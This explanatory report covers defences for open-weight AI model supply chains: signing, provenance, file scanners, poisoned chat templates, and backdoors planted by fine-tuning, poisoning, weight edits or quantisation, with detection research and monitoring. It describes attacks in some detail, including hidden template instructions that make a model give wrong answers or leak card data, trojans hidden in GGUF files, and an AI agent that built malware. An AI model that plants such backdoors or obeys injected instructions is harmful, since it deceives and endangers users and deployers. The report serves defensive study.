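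The companies involved mostly ran the investigations themselves, although OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, said it was working with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done. A deployer who had downloaded an unsigned model that weekend therefore had to rely largely on Hugging Face's assurance that it was genuine. If the model had been signed, the deployer could have checked the signature.

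If an intruder replaced a signed model on the hub, the new files wouldn't match the manifest. The intruder could write a new manifest but couldn't sign it as the developer, whose key or login is kept outside the hub. That protection would disappear if the hub signed models on developers' behalf, because anyone who stole the hub's credentials could also sign them. Google's plan to build signing into uploads would make signatures much more common, but it should leave the signing identity with the developer.

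An intruder might still bypass the signature check in two ways. One is to delete the signature and hope that deployers assume the model never had one. A deployer can guard against this by keeping a list of developers who sign their releases and refusing unsigned files attributed to them. The other is to replace the file with an older version that has a known flaw. The older version's signature would be genuine, so the deployer has to check the version as well as the signer.

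### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who approved a set of files, but the files may still be harmful. A developer can knowingly or unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor in its weights. Google's claim for signing holds only if nobody has compromised the systems where the model was trained. Intruders compromised the software company SolarWinds in a similar way in 2020, inserting malicious code into its update process. Thousands of organisations received the updates with SolarWinds' valid signature.

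A signature on one file also doesn't verify the files around it. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes downloads that contained a genuine program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic and a malicious file. When the victim opened the program, it loaded the malicious file from the same folder. A manifest that covers the whole folder can prevent this kind of attack on a model if the checking software rejects files the manifest doesn't list.

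### Copies that no longer match

Many deployers never run the files that the developer signed. Some use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Others use a fine-tuned version or a merge of several models. These changes alter the weights, so the hashes no longer match and the original signature can't verify the new file. Volunteers make many of these copies. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter's loader also offered several models in GGUF format under another account.

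The person who converts a model can sign the result. The deployer can then check who made the copy, but not what it was made from. Provenance records can supply that information. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a standard that Google uses internally and recommends to others, defines a signed record of how someone produced a file. For a quantised model, the record could list the hash of the original, the conversion program and its settings, and the hash of the new file.

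The standard has levels because some records are easier to fake than others. The lowest level only requires that a record exist. The next requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. The highest also requires the service to protect its records from tampering by its users, so that a dishonest developer can't simply write a false one.

With such a record, a deployer could check the developer's signature on the original and then decide whether to trust the conversion. The deployer might not need to take a quantised copy on trust, because conversion takes fairly little computation and usually gives the same result with the same software and settings. The deployer can therefore repeat it and compare the hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because it requires the training data and expensive hardware, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights. Copies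 without any record have to be traced by other methods.

### Listing the software that runs the model

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. People use it mainly to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Some programs depended on that software through as many as twelve layers of other software, so their owners often didn't know it was there. Provenance records how someone made a product as well as what is in it.

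For an AI product, the list should include the original model, any adapters and any training datasets the developer discloses. A 2025 presentation at SciPy, a scientific software conference, proposed extending the signed manifest to cover datasets.

The bill of materials should also list the software that loads and serves the model, because a flaw in that software can make a harmless-looking file dangerous. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for loading models. An attacker could hide a command in a model's configuration file, and the library would run it when someone loaded the model. Tarre (2026) explains in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* that this worked even with trust_remote_code turned off, which would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. A company with an up-to-date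 bill of materials could search it for those versions instead of inspecting every server.

Attackers also publish malicious software packages directly. In 2026, a package called trevlo on npm, a hub for JavaScript software, ran a hidden script as soon as someone installed it. The script fetched a program that gave attackers remote control of Windows machines, according to The Hacker News. The program's control server also turned up in HiddenLayer's investigation of the fake Privacy Filter, which suggests the same people may have been behind both. Trevlo was malicious from the start, so a signature from its publisher would not have shown that it was safe. But a company that kept a list of its installed packages could have checked within minutes whether trevlo was among them.

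## Can scanning a model file find hidden code or instructions?

A deployer may want to search a model's files for malicious code or instructions before loading them, since a signed model can still be harmful and many models have no signature. Scanners examine the programs, settings and layout of a release. They can't find harmful behaviour trained into the weights, and detecting that takes other methods.

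### Code that runs when a model loads

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a popular library for training models, has long used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. In an ordinary model, the instructions call a function that builds tensors from the stored numbers. But a pickle file can also call almost any other function that Python can import, including ones that run system commands. Loading a malicious pickle can therefore run an attacker's code, even if the user never prompts the model.

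Researchers have warned about the pickle format since 2011, but it is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Major developers now release their language models in safer formats, but people who fine-tune these models sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings.

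A model can also come with its own Python scripts, which developers include when its design is too unusual for the Transformers library to build. The configuration file names the scripts, and the library runs them if the deployer has turned on trust_remote_code, as the victims of the fake Qwen2 models had. Scripts are hard to scan because they are complete programs and can download more code later.

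Leaving the setting off is sensible, but attackers can bypass it through flaws in the loading software, such as the one Pluto Security found in Transformers. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reported similar flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which is installed about 200,000 times a day. A malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it.

### What safetensors prevents

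A safetensors file contains only a header and the weights, so loading it can't make Python call a function. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, and independent auditors have since reviewed its security. Düzgün points out that the loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't add a program at the end. GGUF has no known way to run code during loading either, but its loaders ignore extra bytes after the last tensor.

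The safetensors format protects only the safetensors file itself. The same repository may include Python scripts, a chat template in a separate file and a pickle copy of the weights for older software. A company that accepts only safetensors models should make sure its software doesn't load these other files.

Attackers can also hide data in a model's weights by changing the least significant digits. EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration, hid malware this way. A safetensors file would store the altered weights like any others, but the malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

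### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list of dangerous ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, works this way. The list has to be complete, and the scanner has to read each file exactly as PyTorch would.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan:

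- PickleScan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch looks at the contents. Renaming a malicious file could make the scan fail even though PyTorch loaded the file normally.
- An incorrect checksum in a compressed file stopped the scan, but PyTorch ignores these checksums.
- PickleScan recognised some dangerous modules only by their exact names. If a file used a function from a submodule, PickleScan labelled it "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

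PickleScan's maintainer fixed all three flaws in September 2025, about two months after JFrog reported them. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such flaws, but it published demonstrations that others could check.

Someone had already used a similar trick on Hugging Face. The security company ReversingLabs found two models there with deliberately broken pickle files, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The harmful instructions came before the break, so Python ran them before reaching the error. PickleScan reported the error but not the dangerous functions. The models seem to have stayed online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than an attack on particular victims.

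JFrog recommends rejecting any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have caught the broken files, the renamed files and the files with bad checksums. It wouldn't have helped with the submodules, because that scan finished normally.

A loader can instead allow only a list of permitted functions and block everything else. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, does this. It can block a dangerous function that nobody has thought to forbid, but it also blocks harmless models that need unusual functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would block.

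Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, turn the loader off so that their models keep working. Hugging Face's scanner marks one of flair's popular models as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless, and few users would do the same.

PickleBall makes a list of permitted functions for each library by reading the library's source code to work out what objects its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. This takes a median of 14 seconds. If a model refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it, so a model can still load when the unlisted function belongs to a leftover training record.

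Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list, without running the file | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden actions | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One short permitted list | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
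| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

The paper is inconsistent about ModelScan. One passage says it raised no false alarms, but the results table and another passage give 16.

Five of the malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list, and three fetched their harmful code from elsewhere while loading. ModelTracer missed 40, mostly because it looked for only four kinds of system call, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and ignored file reads and writes. Loading a file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, can also miss malware that behaves differently there. The password stealer behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for sandboxes and virtual machines, according to The Hacker News.

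These results may overstate how well the scanners work. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from earlier scans, so the test includes few attacks that scanners tend to miss. The results for harmless models may make the permitted lists look worse than they are, because Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own model types. The weights-only loader rejected 38% of the models in this test but had trouble with only 15.4% of the popular repositories.

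A list of permitted functions doesn't guarantee safety either, because an attacker might be able to combine them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A chat template can add instructions to the model's input without showing them in the chat window. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm an attacker could do this way without changing the weights.

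Each altered template contained fewer than ten added lines. When a user's message included the phrase "please answer precisely", the template added an instruction for the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Without the phrase, it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

The tests covered 18 models and used 500 factual questions for each of four combinations, a clean or altered template with or without the phrase. With both the altered template and the phrase, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other combinations it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become, one model gave the correct answer, a priest, with the clean template but said a doctor with the altered one.

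A poisoned template can do more damage when the model controls an agent. In one demonstration, an agent shopped on a mock website using a poisoned template triggered by the card fields at checkout. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In a larger test called AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with one model and 69% with another, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues don't think Qwen3-8B was resisting the attack, because in most of the failures it either focused on the user's task or ran out of space to finish its reasoning.

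Some malicious templates contain code meant to run on the deployer's machine, which a restricted template engine can usually block. It can't block harmful instructions the same way, because templates normally add text. To test Hugging Face's scanners, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, which they later removed. The scanners include antivirus, pickle checks and tools from JFrog and another security company. Fogel and colleagues show one completed scan, which raised no warning.

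Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a deployer can extract it from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the developer's official version. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale because many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules, and each change would raise an alarm. A company that uses only a few models should be able to check the differences by hand.

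A hub could instead scan for suspicious patterns, such as a template that checks the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues say this rule would have caught the poisoned files in their evaluation. That is weak evidence, because they designed both the attack and the rule. They also acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the phrase. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when they wrote.

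### The Malspark scan

Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, published on the Malspark website, found five malicious models, all with poisoned templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says the scan analysed 572,184 templates without running them. Düzgün also looked for data hidden at the end of GGUF files.

Simple arithmetic can reveal data hidden at the end of a GGUF model file. The file records where its weights start and where each tensor ends. If the weights start at byte 1,000 and the last tensor ends 9,000 bytes later, the model ends at byte 10,000. A 12,000-byte file would have 2,000 bytes that no loader reads. A few extra bytes might have a harmless explanation, but a whole program would add enough to be noticeable.

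Two of the five malicious models had a Windows trojan of about 11 MB in this space. In one file, the attackers added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, they compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert. Checking the file's length works in both cases because it doesn't depend on recognising the malware.

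The account Mir2k uploaded these two models with clean templates. ThreatRoundup says the account created its repositories on 22 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* says the models appeared on 14 and 16 November. Mir2k added the command that unpacks the trojan on 26 November, the day of Düzgün's scan. A scan of the templates before that change would have found nothing, so hubs and deployers need to scan again after every update. Checking the file's length could have caught both models from the start.

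Loading the models did no harm by itself. The trojan ran only if a user copied the command from the model's answer and ran it. The other three malicious models, from the account timdedid, were dangerous only if the user had given an AI agent permission to run commands. The words "What is" triggered their template, and those words presumably appear in many ordinary questions.

There were probably fewer infections than the 2,428 downloads. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but some of those users would have received the clean template, and many others presumably never ran the command.

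Accounts of the removal also differ. Düzgün found all five models still online on 27 November. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had taken them all down by 29 November, when downloads had reached 2,807. ThreatRoundup's article of 2 December doesn't mention any removal.

Düzgün publishes gguf-radar, an open-source scanner that competes with the tools that missed these models, and so has a reason to stress those tools' failures. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the scan and published the results. Besides scanning, gguf-radar can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra bytes and leave the weights unchanged.

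### One fake model with three traps

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog found a fake fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 on Hugging Face that hid malicious code in Python scripts, two pickle files and a chat template. The scripts and pickle files contained the same code, which stole passwords and access keys. The chat template tried to run commands on the deployer's machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report.

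A deployer with current software would have had some protection. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the pickle files, and Transformers uses a restricted engine that blocks the template's commands. But some servers process templates without this restriction, and neither defence helps a deployer who turns on trust_remote_code, which lets the scripts run.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model, but couldn't identify the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and accidentally published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second malicious model, which contained no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning. A hub could flag repositories that contain scripts but no weights, although some of these would be legitimate.

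Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

### False alarms across a whole hub

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner caught all five malicious models that Düzgün found and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless repositories. Across 3,273,389 repositories, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 650 would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, one person would need nearly 14 weeks of full-time work to check them all.

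A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also be very good. In the PickleBall test, ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless models, though these were all pickle files and many came from specialised libraries. A hub that shows users every alarm may teach them to ignore warnings. Narrower rules would produce fewer alarms but might let more attacks through.

A hub can reduce false alarms for chat templates by scanning identical copies only once. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but these contained only 3,130 different chat templates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, scanning each template once would produce about three false alarms. Hugging Face's staff could also read all 3,130 and then review only new ones. This wouldn't work as well for scripts, which probably vary much more.

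A single deployer has far fewer files to check, so it can use a stricter scanner. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a company that downloads ten models a month would get one false alarm about every eight years. Even at ModelScan's 6.3%, it would get seven or eight a year, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

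## Can anyone tell whether the weights contain a backdoor?

A model can have a clean safetensors file, an official chat template and no scripts, and still do something harmful when a certain trigger appears. Whoever trained or edited the weights may have put the behaviour there. File scanners can't detect it, because the altered weights are ordinary numbers stored where weights belong.

### How a backdoor stays hidden

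Fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. An attacker can add examples in which the prompt contains a trigger and the answer is harmful, and leave the rest normal. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples, so the model learns to give the harmful answer only when the trigger is present.

Ordinary tests have little chance of revealing a backdoor if its trigger is rare. If the trigger turns up in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it at will, for example by putting it in a document the model will read.

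The trigger can be a word or phrase, but it can also be a topic, a style of writing or a date. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger.

A reviewer can search source code for a line that deletes files after a certain date, but a model's weights have no such line. A backdoor's trigger and response depend on many unlabeled numbers, most of which also help the model handle ordinary text. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) points out that analysts can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but can't do anything close to that for models.

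### What it costs to plant one

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. In social-media posts quoted in Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, she called the result a real backdoor and asked whether anyone can trust models that strangers have fine-tuned and advertise as a way to save money.

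These press accounts describe the model's behaviour as reliable but give no success rate, so the experiment is better evidence about cost than about how well the backdoor worked. Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE also found it easy to insert a backdoor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, he describes using small fine-tuning adapters to backdoor five open-weight models of different designs. The models otherwise behaved normally.

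An attacker can also poison the text that a developer collects for the original training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) describes a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Davies and Gal's group at Oxford. The study found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

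That backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, which Anthropic measured on 300 clean passages with and without the trigger. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic's caution that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made roughly 800 backdoored models from six open-weight originals, usually poisoning 10% of the training examples. The table shows their strongest backdoor of each type. The main figure is the percentage of test prompts on which the backdoor worked with the trigger, and the figure in brackets is the same model's rate without the trigger.

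| Effect of the backdoor | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Gives strongly negative answers | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Speaks badly of one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

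Some of these attempts failed, and model size doesn't explain which ones. Digital Trends reports that Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise, but there was no such trend among the three Llama models. An attacker can keep trying and upload only the version that works.

An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without any training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described a technique called Lazarus, which repurposes fewer than ten rarely active neurons. For comparison, Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the altered neurons detect a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command, which an agent may then run.

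Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack, and Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. These reports are only modestly reassuring, because nobody has a reliable way to check weights for a backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't try every possibility. Llama 3's vocabulary allows roughly two quadrillion three-token phrases. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that tries to narrow the search using the model's own output.

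Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the method:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally open a chat. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of memorised training data, including examples that contain the trigger.
2. It picks out short pieces of this text that could be triggers.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
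4. It ranks the pieces by how strongly they produce the signs of a backdoor.

One sign of a backdoor is that the model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is a fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next word is. For example, if eight next words are equally likely and a trigger then makes one of them certain, entropy drops from 3 bits to zero.

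Backdoors also tend to respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the defender. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

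Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and backdoored. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and reports a low false-positive rate, but gives no number for either. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

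An outside test found a weakness in the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test covered one model and a small sample, and it left out the rest of the scanner. But if a trigger has no fixed wording, the model may have no phrase to leak.

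### How the newest benchmark scores the search

*ToxScreen*, from July 2026, gives the defender the weights and a description of the behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean copy of the model.

Hughes and colleagues first tried three methods that use the model's gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would affect the output) to build text that provokes the behaviour. None of the methods found a planted trigger, but they did produce jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

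Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, tried every entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they worked. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

A real defender would probably do worse, because the list might not include the trigger. Hughes and colleagues also inserted each candidate at the position they had used in training, which a defender might not know. Searching for a single-token trigger takes about 3.6 million prompts per model, which is feasible, but trying every pair of tokens from the same list would take about 86 billion.

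The search can also raise false alarms, although the benchmark doesn't give one overall rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for answering harmful requests worked 97% of the time, but the median random token worked 53% of the time. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th because ordinary tokens worked better. The abstract's claim that the search succeeds "wherever the backdoor is effective" is therefore overstated.

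To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the behaviour of interest, such as refusal, depends on the model's weights for a given prompt. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the normal refusal mechanism, so this dependence drops sharply. They divide the measurement with a candidate string by the measurement without it:

ratio = dependence with the candidate / dependence without it

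If the two measurements are 2 and 10, the ratio is 0.2. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false leads and almost none of the real triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so someone should test the rule on models that weren't used to choose it.

Hughes and colleagues tied one backdoor to various ways of naming one American president, but the names of two other presidents also activated it in up to 97% of cases. A defender might find such a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger, and an attacker might not want it because customers could set it off by accident.

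### Looking for odd behaviour

A deployer can also look for signs of tampering without searching for the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, the backdoored models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' scores, but their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that made models answer harmful requests lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed a model's tone raised it.

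Hughes and colleagues suggest using this as a warning sign. But they found the shift by comparing each model with a clean one they had fine-tuned on the same data. A deployer who has only the suspect model can't make that comparison, and wouldn't know whether a low score came from a backdoor or careless fine-tuning.

A model that misbehaves when given almost any odd string is also suspicious, and a deployer may want to reject it even if nobody planted a backdoor.

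### Comparing the weights with the original

A deployer with a trusted original can subtract the original's weights from those of the model being checked. A hash is enough if the model should be an exact copy. Subtraction is more useful for a fine-tuned version, whose weights should differ.

Microsoft recommends this check before deployment and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

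Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these AI auditors. He adds in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would catch an attacker who tries to evade it. Such an attacker could plant the backdoor by fine-tuning, which spreads the changes across the weights much as legitimate fine-tuning does.

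"Abliterated" models are hard to check for backdoors by comparing them with their originals. Removing the safeguards changes the weights, and a second, hidden change could be hard to distinguish from the advertised one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 of these models on Hugging Face in November 2026, mostly from individuals. Comparison also misses a backdoor that was already in the original.

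### Inspecting the activations

When a trigger appears, a backdoored model's activations may change in a recognisable way. A linear probe tests for this by multiplying each activation by a number and adding up the results to get a score. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

For Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Anthropic later tried to detect the backdoors in these models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes used only general questions and no knowledge of the trigger.

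The same paper warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe. A probe also can detect a backdoor only when its trigger is present, so a low score before deployment doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Even if a backdoor can be recognised in the activations, it may not be possible to switch it off. Harabor and colleagues tried this in 16 models by pushing the activations in the direction found using Anthropic's general questions, but it worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction based on the actual trigger worked better, but a deployer wouldn't know the trigger.

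*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests a reason. It studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected a trigger weren't always the ones that controlled the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch.

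### What the undetectability theorem proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir asked whether a company that pays someone else to train a model could be sure it has no backdoor. They proved two main theorems, which make different assumptions about what the company can see.

If the company can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Finding even one input on which the altered and original models disagree would require forging a signature, which is infeasible without the private key. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the added component.

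The stronger theorem applies even when a company has all the weights and the training data. It covers certain simple models, including those trained with random Fourier features. In that method, the trainer chooses the early part of the network at random and trains only what follows. A dishonest trainer instead chooses numbers for the early part that look random but contain a secret pattern. To distinguish them from truly random ones, the company would have to solve a problem related to Learning With Errors, the hard problem that homomorphic encryption also relies on.

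So if these cryptographic assumptions hold, no scanner can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. But the stronger theorem doesn't cover large language models, because their developers train all the layers. For the models it does cover, it shows only that a careful attacker can build an undetectable backdoor. Someone who fine-tunes a model on ten bad examples hasn't built one, and may leave memorised text, fuzzy triggers or unusual activations that a defender can find.

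The theorem also assumes that the company has no trusted version to compare with. A company that has the developer's original can detect any change to it, however well disguised.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantising a model rounds its weights, and an attacker can use the rounding to activate a backdoor. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears only when two weights add up to more than 5.5. If both are 2.6, their total is 5.2 and the model behaves normally. Rounding to whole numbers turns both into 3, and the total of 6 activates the behaviour.

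Rounding errors normally go in both directions and partly cancel out. An attacker can choose weights whose errors reinforce each other, and can adjust each weight within the range that rounds to the same value until the full-precision model looks harmless. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) demonstrated such attacks on language models.

A backdoor that quantisation activates can get around several checks. The full-precision model passes its tests, its signature is genuine, and a deployer who repeats the quantisation gets the expected hash. The deployer may even be the one who activates the backdoor, by quantising a model it has already approved. The remedy is to test the quantised version that will run, although an unknown trigger is just as hard to find in that version.

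### Reducing the danger without finding the backdoor

A company can avoid many possible attackers by fine-tuning the developer's signed original in-house instead of downloading a stranger's version. The resulting model still depends on the developer's training data and the examples the company uses for fine-tuning, so the company should control who can change both.

Retraining may weaken an existing backdoor. In the 2025 poisoning study, 50 to 100 good examples made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it, according to Briefly. But those examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so making them requires knowing the trigger, which a deployer wouldn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a more promising method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model against it.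 In the models tested, this improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Retraining also carries a small risk, because some backdoors become active only after fine-tuning.

Deleting parts of the model is less dependable. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from models with a backdoor for answering harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When the backdoor instead made answers negative, removing 90% of a model left it useless at the test and made the backdoor work more often.

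A deployer can limit what a model is able to do even without knowing whether its weights contain a backdoor. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring a person to approve risky actions. An agent that can't run commands can't carry out the attack in the Lazarus demonstration. These limits wouldn't stop the kind of backdoor that Paxton-Fear planted, because the harm comes when someone later runs the flawed code the model wrote. A company that uses a model to write software also has to review and test the code, as it would with code from a programmer it didn't know.

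## What can runtime monitoring catch, and who controls it?

Tests before deployment can miss a backdoor, and even a model without a backdoor may answer requests it should refuse. Runtime monitoring checks a model while people are using it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel company runs an open-weight model as a booking assistant, and a customer asks it to move a flight. With full monitoring, the request would go through these steps:

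1. The company's software checks the customer's account and how many requests it has sent recently.
2. A guard model reads the request and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. The main model starts working. A probe may read its activations, and if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a guard can read that too.
4. The model asks to use a tool, such as the booking system. A separate program compares this with a list of permissions. It might let the assistant look up this customer's bookings but nobody else's, and require a person to approve large refunds.
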